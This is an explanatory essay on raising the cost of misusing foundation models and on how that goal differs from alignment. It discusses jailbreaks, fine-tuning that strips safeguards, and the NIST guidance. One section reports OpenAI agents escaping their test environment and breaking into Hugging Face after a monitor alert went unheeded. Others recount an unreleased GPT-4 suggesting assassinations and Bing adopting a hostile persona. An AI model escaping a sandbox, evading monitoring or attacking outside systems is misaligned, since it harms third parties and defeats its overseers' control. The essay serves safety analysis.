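# Raising the cost of misusing foundation models, and how that goal differs from alignment

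## What makes foundation models dual-use, and what does it mean to raise the cost of misuse?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt or prompt to do many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models, and so do many tools for writing software, searching documents and making images. The same breadth attracts people with bad intentions, because a model that can explain immunology and repair code can also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents.

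Raising the cost of misuse means making harmful uses require so much money, time, skill, data, computing power or risk of punishment that fewer people can or will carry them out. This differs from alignment, which tries to make a model's own aims and behaviour match what its developers, its users or society intend, although some techniques serve both goals. *Self-Destructing Models: Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses of Foundation Models*, a 2022 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues, uses the economic phrasing in its title, along with "dual use", a much older term that shapes how governments and developers think about the problem.

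### Models, weights and safeguards

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training, so anyone who has the weights has the model. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). The provider can then see requests, block some of them, close accounts and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. The options for undoing such a release are "severely limited", according to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

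Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data, which adjusts its weights. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while someone else might fine-tune the same model on dangerous material or train it to stop refusing requests. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models through the API without giving them the weights, and the institute cautions that customers can weaken a model's refusals this way too.

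A safeguard is any measure, inside or outside the model, meant to prevent misuse or make it harder. Refusal training works inside the model. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. A classifier is usually outside the model. It is a separate program, often a small model itself, that scores requests or answers for signs of misuse, and the provider blocks or reviews those that score high. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that does so for most harmful requests in a given domain. In January 2025 the institute described safeguards as "often underdeveloped and brittle", saying that models with refusal training would often comply once an adversary reworded the request.

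The institute distinguishes jailbreaking from stealing a model. Someone who copies the weights from a company's servers has gained unauthorised access, whereas a paying customer who jailbreaks the model has legitimate access but uses the model in an unauthorised way. Better server security therefore does not prevent jailbreaking.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine, a textbook or an older model. If a poisoner could do just as well using a local library, the model provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. The institute uses a closely related concept, "marginal risk", which is the additional or novel risk of misuse that a particular model introduces.

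### Two older meanings of dual use

In export control, dual-use goods are those with both civilian and military applications. Carbon fibre is used in bicycles and missile casings, and a precise machine tool can cut parts for a car or a uranium centrifuge. Governments rarely ban such goods outright. They draw up lists with technical thresholds, and exporters must apply for a licence to ship a listed item, so officials can ask who the buyer is and what they want it for. The best-known common list is kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement among some forty states.

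Biologists apply the term to research findings that could be used for benefit or harm, whether or not the use is military. The standard example dates from 2011, when two groups reported bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The work might help health agencies recognise a coming pandemic, but it might also help somebody start one. A US advisory board on biosecurity first asked the journals to withhold the details, then reversed its advice after the groups revised their manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012. That year, the US government narrowed its oversight to "dual use research of concern", which it defined using a list of fifteen pathogens and toxins and seven categories of experiment.

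Customs officers can stop export-controlled goods at the border, but nobody can recall a published research result. Foundation models can resemble either, depending on how they are released. A hosted model is like export-controlled goods because the provider decides who can use it and can later change that decision. Releasing the weights is much closer to publishing a result.

### A drug-discovery model turned around

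*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes the example that brought the biologists' worry into AI. Urbina's employer, a small American company, had built a model that proposes new molecules for medicines and avoids those it predicts to be toxic. While preparing for a Swiss conference on new technologies and weapons, the researchers reversed that preference so that the model favoured toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed some 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents and unfamiliar compounds that it predicted to be more toxic still.

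The researchers made none of these molecules. Turning a file of candidate compounds into a weapon would also take a competent chemist, controlled ingredients, equipment and some means of delivery. The AI Safety Institute points out in its 2025 draft that harm to public safety often requires a whole chain of tasks, that a model helps with only some of them, and that existing controls on physical materials may matter more than anything a developer does to the model. Urbina's model was also a specialised tool, not a foundation model. The institute expressly excludes such tools from its guidelines, though it acknowledges that people can misuse them too.

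Even so, the episode shows the core of the dual-use problem. A drug developer needs to know what makes a molecule poisonous in order to avoid it. Removing that knowledge from the model would make it useless to a poisoner but also worse at finding safe medicines. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Filtering biological sequences out of the training data, one of the institute's suggested measures, would also make a model less useful to vaccine researchers.

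The harm therefore often lies in the user's purpose, which may not be evident from the request. Hospital security staff and an extortionist might use exactly the same words to ask how a piece of ransomware spreads. Refusal training can't distinguish between them, so a provider has to learn something about the user. Several of the institute's suggestions rely on such knowledge: reserving high-risk capabilities for users who pose less risk, giving cybersecurity professionals a model before the public gets it, and letting vetted researchers work with versions that have fewer safeguards.

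Dual use describes only cases where refusing everyone would also block good uses, so it does not cover everything people call misuse. Sexual images of children, for example, have no good use, so the developer can refuse every request for them.

### The definition of 2023

The term entered American AI policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. To count as a "dual-use foundation model" under the order, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that it learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. It must also either perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be a model that "could be easily modified" to do so.

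Three examples illustrate the last condition. A model might qualify by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses across many targets. Or it might permit the evasion of human control through deception. This third example is closer to a failure of alignment than to misuse, since a model can escape its overseers without a malicious user. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's emphasis seems to have shifted on this point. The first draft of its guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), included deception and obfuscation in its opening list of misuse risks, but the corresponding list in the 2025 draft leaves them out.

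Two details of the definition bear on the cost of misuse. The first example concerns lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts, so the drafters were already considering how much skill a harmful task demands and how far a model reduces it. The second detail is that a model that could help build a weapon counts as dual-use even if the version on sale refuses to help. The phrase about easy modification shows that the drafters were considering what the model can do once someone has got past the refusals. A safeguard therefore changes what someone must do to reach the dual-use capability, without removing the capability itself.

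President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the institute had already copied the definition into the guidelines that the order required the Commerce Department to produce. Most discussion of the term still starts from that wording.

### Where the NIST guidelines stand

The guidelines, numbered NIST AI 800-1, are voluntary and meant mainly for the companies that first develop a model. The institute published the first draft in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In response, the institute gave more weight to marginal risk, added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, and adapted the advice for developers of open models. Both drafts set seven objectives for developers,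 including anticipating misuse before training, measuring the risk, protecting the weights, and monitoring and public disclosure after release.

No final version seems to have followed. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends on 15 March 2025, when the second consultation closed. The document is still on a list of current drafts that NIST (2026) updated on 2 March, but this is weak evidence because the list also includes drafts from 2019. As of late 2026, the document is most safely described as a detailed second draft without legal force, written under an order that is no longer in force.

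By January 2026 the institute had also become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for the centre that March concern the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. They do not explicitly mention misuse by a model's own users. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name reflects an executive order of September 2026 that, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. Readers who search only for the old term will therefore miss much of the recent American guidance.

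NIST is still working on misuse, but across several documents, mostly about how to measure it and how to respond to it. In January 2026 the centre asked for comments on a guide to benchmark tests of language models, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. On 24 November it opened consultation on a draft about uplift with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and comments are due by 22 February. Between the two came a report on handling incidents, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes as covering harms from misuse as well as attacks on the systems themselves. MeriTalk adds that NIST is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction in its main guide to incident response.

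### Does the label exclude anything?

A sceptic can object that calling a technology dual-use is uninformative, because nearly every general technology, including kitchen knives, chemistry textbooks, encryption and electricity, serves both good and bad ends. The official definition gives this objection some support. Many models that anyone can download now exceed its size threshold, and capable models are by design applicable in a wide range of contexts, so the clause about dangerous tasks is nearly all that separates dual-use models from other capable ones. After the first lines of its guidelines, the institute shortens "dual-use foundation models" to "foundation models", which is convenient but also suggests that "dual-use" added little.

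The objection applies to the bare term "dual-use", but much less to the term as older fields came to use it. In export control and biosecurity, it became useful when somebody tied it to a specific item and a specific danger. Export officials control particular alloys and machines above particular thresholds, rather than all metals. Biosecurity officials narrowed the term by adding "of concern" and a list.

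A list is harder to write for foundation models, because each model is a single item with thousands of uses and developers cannot reliably predict which capabilities a new model will have. The institute replaces the list with threat profiles, in which a developer writes down who might misuse the model, which malicious task they would attempt, how the model would help, and how harm would result. One capability can appear in several profiles. For instance, automated discovery of software flaws gets separate profiles for a criminal organisation and a state, because they would use it differently. The developer then compares the model with the tools each attacker already has.

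Some commentators wanted the first draft to make finer distinctions. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, asked the institute to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. The distinction is sensible, but the Urbina case suggests that it is not clear-cut. The danger in a drug-discovery model is fairly predictable, but whether anyone is harmed still depends on who uses it and why.

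Calling a model "dual-use" therefore conveys almost no information. It is more informative to claim that the model lets a person without training in chemistry complete a step that used to require a chemist, because people can test that claim and see from it that the barrier the model lowers is skill.

### What misuse costs the attacker

The cost of misuse is everything a person needs in order to use a model for harm. Money pays for subscriptions, rented hardware and stolen accounts. Time includes the hours spent on failed attempts and the delay before anything works. Skill includes both knowledge of the subject, such as chemistry or network intrusion, and the separate ability to get past safeguards. An attacker who wants to retrain an open-weight model also needs data. If the developer removed a dangerous subject from the training material, the right data may be scarce or secret. Retraining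 also takes computing power, as does running a large model.

The risk of punishment works differently, because most attackers never pay it. It enters the calculation as a chance of losing an account, of coming to the attention of the police, or of prison. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard treatment of such choices in 1968, and a simplified version of it fits here. Suppose an attacker values success at *V* and expects to succeed with probability *p*. The attempt costs *c* in money, time and the rest, and with probability *q* it leads to a punishment as bad as losing *L*. The attempt is worth making only if

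*pV* > *c* + *qL*.

A safeguard can act on any of these terms. Identity checks raise *q*. Removing knowledge from the model raises *c*. A classifier that catches most harmful requests lowers *p*, which has much the same effect as making each attempt take longer. If an attempt takes two hours and one in ten succeeds, a success takes twenty hours on average. Not every attacker weighs these terms, and some people bent on violence may care little about *L*, but they still run out of money, patience or ability. The definition therefore includes both people who *can* and people who *will* carry out a harmful use, since some attackers decide that it is not worth the effort and others would go ahead regardless but lack the means.

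The components can also substitute for one another. An attacker can use money to hire skilled people, or more computing power to save time. A measure that raises only one component may achieve little against an attacker who has plenty of another, because attackers will choose the easiest combination they can find. The effort required also varies between attackers. The first person to discover a jailbreak may spend weeks on it, but if they post it online, the next thousand people can learn it in a minute. The institute therefore tells developers to consider what information about bypassing their safeguards may become public, and how quickly they could respond.

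It follows from the definition of uplift that protecting one model can at most cancel that model's uplift. Suppose a harmful task takes 300 hours using books and 40 with an unprotected model. A safeguard that adds 100 hours brings the total to 140, so the model still saves the attacker more than half the labour. A safeguard that adds 1,000 hours raises the total only to 300, because the attacker would go back to the books. Any further protection has to come from outside the model, and in its 2024 draft the institute asks developers to look for barriers that stop the harm however easy the model has made the earlier steps. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen what their customers ask for.

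Safe makers have long accepted this idea. No safe is impregnable, and the American testing firm Underwriters Laboratories rates some safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attacker with ordinary tools, with fifteen minutes for one class and thirty for another. Buyers choose a rating based on the contents and how long guards need to arrive. The institute likewise says that its practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. Because attackers keep learning after a model is released, it suggests that developers leave a "margin of safety" between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they anticipate in the real world. It also suggests that they change or postpone the release if the remaining risk is still too great.

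Raising the cost of misuse means that fewer attackers succeed, though some still will. How much this helps depends on the harm they could do. A bank that cuts its fraud losses by 99 per cent has nearly solved its problem. But if attackers are trying to build a weapon that could kill thousands, stopping 99 out of a hundred may matter little if the last one succeeds.

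## How does making misuse expensive differ from aligning a model?

Researchers disagree about whose intentions an aligned model should follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, any of which may apply depending on the context. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) count only the developer's intentions, because that seems to be more common for the most advanced systems. The choice affects whether misuse counts as misalignment. A chatbot that helps a customer write ransomware follows its user's intentions but not those of a developer who wanted it to refuse.

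One way to distinguish misuse from misalignment is to ask who the adversary is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It defines misalignment as the system itself knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend, where "knowingly" is broad enough to include biases picked up in training. The paper separates the two because they need different defences. The developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of a malicious user's reach. With a misaligned model, the developer first tries to train better behaviour, and then treats the model as an untrusted insider in case the training failed. Real cases can involve both, and the paper gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal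 to help it copy its weights.

### Conduct and outlay

An evaluator judges alignment by what a model does, and the difficulty of misuse by the time and money an attacker has to spend. These measures can diverge even in a single test. Suppose one model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and another refuses 99.9 per cent. Both behave well, and the second is only slightly better. But if each attempt fails independently with probability *r*, an attacker who keeps asking needs 1/(1 − *r*) attempts on average to succeed, which is 100 for the first model and 1,000 for the second. At a minute per attempt, that takes less than two hours for the first model and nearly seventeen for the second.

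Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from refusals and may find a universal jailbreak, after which further requests take almost no effort. The provider can also make misuse harder without changing the model's behaviour. If it closes an account after ten harmful requests, an attacker facing the model that refuses 99 per cent of them will go through about ten accounts before one attempt succeeds.

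The two goals also concern different people. Alignment protects ordinary users from harmful output they didn't seek, while making misuse expensive is meant to hinder people who intend harm. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar credit reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer, with making chatbots fit for public use. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would produce offensive stereotypes when given the opening words of a sentence about Muslims, and Meta withdrew a model called Galactica within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. After RLHF, ordinary users rarely ran into such output, and people who jailbreak a chatbot do so deliberately.

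The essay argues that alignment is nearly useless against a determined adversary. A government can train its own model, and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to strip the refusals from an open one. But alignment "raises the bar" for casual adversaries, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages. The essay compares this with content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage, rather than with software security, where one can be catastrophic. This comparison is reasonable for a chatbot that writes unpleasant text, but it is much less reassuring for a model that can help with weapons or intrusions, and most of the interest in raising the cost of misuse comes from those risks.

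Alignment work is mostly done by training, which changes the model itself. Some measures that raise the cost of misuse also change the model, but many don't, such as identity checks on accounts, security for the servers that hold the weights, and criminal penalties. Shah and colleagues even include hardening society, for example by patching critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker who obtains a dangerous capability gains less from it.

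Success is also easier to describe for alignment, at least in theory, because a fully aligned model would do what its developer intended in every situation, including ones nobody tested. Making misuse harder has no such end point, so a developer can only aim to make it hard enough for the attackers it expects. Shah and colleagues propose estimating that difficulty with red teams, testers who play the attacker. Real attackers may try much harder than the testers, so the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. The researchers write that red teaming can already quantify how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

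### Four combinations

A model can do well on one goal and badly on the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in 2023, was aligned by the standards of its day but very cheap to misuse. It politely refused most people who asked for something dangerous. Yet Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) reports that researchers from Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere removed many of its safeguards for $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, after which it answered nearly any harmful request. Removing safeguards from Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat took similar money and effort.

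If OpenAI had closed the fine-tuning service, people could no longer have used it to misuse the model, but the original model would have behaved exactly as before. So how hard a model is to misuse depends on how a company offers it as well as on the model itself, and a hosted model that anyone can fine-tune has a risk profile closer to that of an open-weight model.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023 was both poorly aligned and easy to misuse. Guest and colleagues call it blatantly misaligned and think existing techniques, particularly RLHF, could have made it less so. *The AI Alignment Paradox* quotes a conversation in which a *New York Times* reporter goaded it into an evil persona simply by persisting ("I could hack into any system"). The harm was small, mainly because the chatbot could not do what it talked about. Online trolls needed no money or special skill to get Tay, an earlier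 Microsoft chatbot, to post abuse in 2016, and the company took it down very soon after its release.

A misaligned model can still be hard to misuse if few people have access to it. In 2026 OpenAI had an internal research model that, according to the company's technical report, only a few employees used and the company never meant to release. A criminal who wanted it would have had to steal the weights or recruit an employee. Those barriers did not change the model's own behaviour, which led to the break-in described below.

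Developers want the remaining combination, a model that is both aligned and costly to misuse, and it is the hardest to illustrate with a product. Companies that put classifiers and account checks around a well-behaved hosted model are aiming for it, but how close they get varies with the attacker and from month to month. The self-destructing model that Henderson and colleagues built in the laboratory is a clearer example. It worked well on its intended task, but when a simulated adversary retrained it for a harmful one, it did about as well as an untrained model would, so the adversary gained little by starting with it. Stanford HAI notes that the setting was constrained, and a narrow model that does its one job is aligned only in a limited sense.

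These labels can change, and both properties come in degrees. But in 2023, a buyer who knew only that a model politely refused harmful requests could not tell whether someone could misuse it for twenty cents or would need a skilled team.

### A break-in with no malicious user

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers OpenAI's account of the incident and a separate analysis by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The staff who ran the tests were authorised to do so and meant no harm to Hugging Face, and no criminal had stolen or tricked the model.

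OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Two models took part, but an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work" was mainly responsible. The company traced the behaviour to May, when agents that could not finish their tasks began leaving notes for one another.

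Most measures that raise the cost of misuse had no human attacker to stop or deter here. The staff would have passed an identity check because they were who they said they were. In the previous section's inequality, nobody stood to gain *V* from breaking into Hugging Face, and nobody was weighing the punishment *L*. An extortionist who uses a model to break into the same company may be deterred by the prospect of prison, or give up when the provider closes a third account. Agents in a test have no account to lose, and threatening the researchers with prosecution would only have made them more careful, since they were not planning an attack.

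The distinction is less clear for the other terms. Better defences at Hugging Face would have made the break-in harder whether the intruder was an agent or a human. Monitoring and access limits also help against both, provided that somebody applies them to the model and acts on what the monitoring finds. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the run was allowed to continue for another week. OpenAI has since said it will introduce controls, which resemble those one would place on an untrusted employee. It says it will restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, with an automatic pause if nobody resolves it.

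OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. This is the company's own figure, and it does not show that the same setup would withstand someone trying to defeat it. But if the figure is roughly right, much of a model's behavior depends on the instructions and software around it, so alignment does not depend only on the weights either.

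The incident also weakens a prediction in the essay on accidental and intentional harms. In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues wrote that society would have to prepare for well-resourced people misusing AI "well before" it had to prepare for rogue AI. The espionage campaign that attackers ran through Anthropic's Claude in 2025 came less than a year before the incident. Developers now have to work on both problems at once.

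### What a model cannot know about its user

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known argument against looking for safety inside the model. Its main example is phishing, in which an email lures someone to a malicious page or attachment. Such an email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click a link. The text is ordinary, and a marketing department could ask for the same email. The danger lies in the linked page, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails.

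The essay describes the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. The essay also cites research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading stories on social media had fifty times the effect of false ones, so a propagandist does not need the model to lie. They can have it summarise real news accurately and add the misleading frame afterwards.

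A phisher can misuse even a perfectly aligned model without a jailbreak. The model would write a persuasive email for a phisher who seems to work in marketing. Developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, the usual complaint, but that would not prevent this kind of misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person depicted consented. They then removed these images from the exceptions, but added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudes, since this does far less harm than refusing to write emails would. Each case depends on how many legitimate requests a refusal would block, which is a matter of degree.

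That correction is a better guide than the essay's title because it turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help anyone choose. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that aligning models is not useless. Their argument also weakens as models take on whole jobs. An agent that writes the email, builds the page behind the link and collects the passwords has access to everything that makes the scheme criminal. The attacker can still split the work so that no single request looks suspicious, but that takes time and skill.

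The essay favors raising the cost of misuse much more than alignment. It argues that any model can be misused, which leaves open how much effort the misuse takes. It also argues that the provider of a closed model can detect malicious use afterwards far more easily than it can build safety into the model. An analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes a real attack to match them against, while the model has to judge each request when it arrives. The essay adds that the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter attackers, though in 2024 it found little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked.

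### Prohibition and price

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues also argued for separating the goals in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (February 2026), but they divided them differently. They define capability control as setting and enforcing limits on what a model may do, so that nobody can draw out a forbidden capability, whether through innocent use or an attack. Developers can do this by choosing the training data, changing the model's weights or internal workings, or placing filters and rules around the finished system.

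The main argument for distinguishing capability control from alignment is that alignment has to adapt to context. An answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit that flexibility by passing off harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control would instead impose hard limits. For example, a model would not give detailed operational guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whoever asked and whatever reason they gave.

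Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model can't verify the context of a request, and they conclude that defences should mostly sit outside the model. Their position can be reconciled with hard limits because the two approaches suit different requests. A hard limit makes sense where almost nobody has a legitimate need for the answer, but it makes no sense for persuasive emails. Dual-use requests fall between these cases, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that a model that remains useful will retain some dangerous knowledge.

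They also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Refusal training mostly suppresses a capability, so the model still has it but does not normally show it. Removal would leave nothing to draw out. Filtering the training data and unlearning, which tries to erase particular knowledge from a trained model, are both meant to achieve removal, but several studies have found that traces of supposedly unlearned material later re-emerged. Even thorough removal may not last, since a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from the harmless facts that remain. Evaluators also have no reliable way to certify that a capability is absent rather than just missing from their test results.

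When the goal is to make misuse harder, suppressing a capability and removing it are two ends of a scale of attacker effort. An attacker may recover a suppressed capability with one clever prompt or a little retraining, but has to supply any knowledge that has been fully removed.

The "alignment tax" is the time, computing power and performance that developers lose when they align a model. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that capability control, rather than alignment proper, causes most of the lost performance. They point to over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and attribute it to the guardrails rather than to any weakness in following instructions. Their conjecture is plausible but unproven. They admit that current training mixes the two goals so thoroughly that it is hard to tell which one causes a given loss. Over-refusal is also only one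 kind of loss, and it is weak evidence about whether a model becomes worse at mathematics or programming. A developer could test the conjecture by training one copy of a model only to follow instructions and another to respect the guardrails as well, then comparing them on ordinary work.

Making misuse impossible is a different goal from making it difficult. An absolute prohibition fails if one extraction succeeds, however much time or money it took, but if the goal is to make misuse difficult, it matters a great deal whether the extraction took an afternoon or a year. A prohibition would also require a developer to keep hardening a model even after attackers had found it quicker to use books. It applies to everyone, whereas a developer trying to make misuse difficult can set low barriers for vetted users and high ones for anonymous users.

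Siddiqui and colleagues note that prohibitions enforced outside the model can sometimes give firm guarantees about actions, such as an agent's access to a bank account. Software that never passes on payment instructions will block a payment even if someone has manipulated the model into requesting it. Guarantees about knowledge are much harder to give because the model can express the same knowledge in countless forms.

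In response to the objection that knowledge cannot be removed cleanly, the paper argues that raising the cost of extracting a capability is "a valuable security goal in itself", because most realistic adversaries have limited resources, even if one with unlimited resources would succeed. The expected result in practice is therefore that misuse becomes more expensive, although preventing it entirely would be preferable.

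### Can alignment make misuse cheaper?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the two goals can conflict. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system better than humans at virtually every intellectual task, but they think a milder version of the conflict may exist for current models.

The simplest argument that alignment conflicts with preventing misuse is conceptual. A system perfectly aligned with a group does what that group wants, so if the group is a dictator's inner circle, everyone outside it is in danger, and better alignment increases the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not find this decisive, because the group could include every being whose interests count morally. Nobody would then be left outside, and nothing in the concept of alignment makes misuse more likely. Whether alignment research helps bad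 actors therefore depends on what the techniques do in practice.

They look mainly at two families of techniques: learning from feedback, which includes RLHF, and representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. Both are general tools for making a model do what their user wants. A developer can use them to make a model honest, and someone else with the weights can use them to make it deceitful. The inventors of constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF in which a model supplies the feedback, conceded that their method would also make it easier to train "pernicious systems". *The AI Alignment Paradox* makes the related claim that a more virtuous model is easier to make vicious.

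Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to a poisoner, unless harmlessness training stops it from helping him. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had gone through a round of RLHF for helpfulness but not yet the later round for harmlessness. When a tester played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in AI and named them. OpenAI never intended to release that version. In one sense it was better aligned with its user than the public GPT-4, and it was plainly more dangerous. This is one tester's account, but it shows this effect in a real model.

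Whether better alignment makes misuse harder depends on who the bad actor is. Guest and colleagues call the actor with whom a system is aligned its principal, and speak of a "bad principal problem" when that actor wants to do harm. If the principal is a responsible company and the would-be poisoner is a customer, a model better aligned with the company will refuse more often, which makes misuse harder. But a malicious government with its own model is itself the principal, so better alignment gives it a more reliable tool. A thief who copies the weights, or a customer who can fine-tune the model, moves from the ordinary customer's position towards the government's.

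Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, so much of the research on this would probably exist even if nobody cared about safety. A particular alignment paper then makes misuse easier only by what it adds to what would have existed anyway. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini is sceptical of the philosopher Inchul Yum's broader claim that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe on balance because malicious people find aligned systems easier to control.

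Not every alignment technique has this drawback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung single out robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. It makes a model harder to redirect and does not obviously help anyone redirect it. Corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system or shut it down, is more problematic because a system that is easy for its overseers to correct may also be easy for a thief to repurpose.

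The paper describes its conclusion as necessarily speculative and examines only a few techniques. A modest version of the conclusion seems right, which is that some alignment methods make a model more useful to whoever controls it and so lower the cost of misuse when that person is malicious. This does not mean developers should align their models less. Bing was poorly aligned, and that did not make it harder to misuse. Controlling who can instruct and retrain a model matters more as the model gets better at following instructions.

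### Is harmlessness not already part of alignment?

Many alignment researchers would say this distinction is artificial. An aligned model is commonly described as helpful, honest and harmless, and a harmless model declines to help a poisoner. If a jailbreak makes it comply, it has failed to act as its developer intended, which is what misalignment means. Refusal training, the standard safeguard against misuse, is also standard alignment training. On this view, raising the cost of misuse just means keeping a model aligned when users try to subvert it, and doesn't need a separate name. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss a version of this view as the "alignment sufficiency" hypothesis, that a fully aligned model would need no separate control of its capabilities.

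For refusal training, the objection is largely correct. Any improvement that makes refusals hold up when requests are reworded serves both goals, so there is little point in arguing over which budget should pay for it. Shah and colleagues list refusal training among their measures against misuse, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat much the same work as alignment.

But two goals can be distinct even when the same method serves both. Exercise helps people lose weight and get stronger, but a doctor who measures only a patient's weight will not know whether the patient has become stronger. Similarly, the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests is a poor measure of what a persistent attacker would have to spend. A provider that closes abusive accounts makes misuse more expensive without changing the model's alignment. The phishing email is an even stronger counterexample to the objection,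 since a model can write it for a criminal while acting exactly as its developer intended.

Developers have to measure a model's behavior separately from the resources an attacker would need to misuse it, because a company could know everything about the first and still not know the second. This would remain true even if "alignment" were defined to cover the whole system, including its accounts, its monitoring and the law behind them, so that any misuse counted as a failure of alignment with society. Someone who thinks alignment is sufficient could use the term this way, and the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to permitting it.

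## Which misuse threats can higher costs address?

A threat model, such as a threat profile in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines, describes who the attacker is and what the AI model would supply. It should also cover what the attacker lacks, how many requests they would need, and how much harm one success would cause, so that readers can judge whether higher costs would stop them.

Higher costs help only when they fall on something the attacker is short of, which varies between attackers. A lone poisoner with no training in chemistry lacks skill. He might get what he needs from a model in a few dozen exchanges, and he could kill many people by succeeding once. Someone who runs fake dating profiles for money already knows what to write but lacks the time to message thousands of people at once. He needs the model every day, and each success costs one victim some savings.

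### What the model adds

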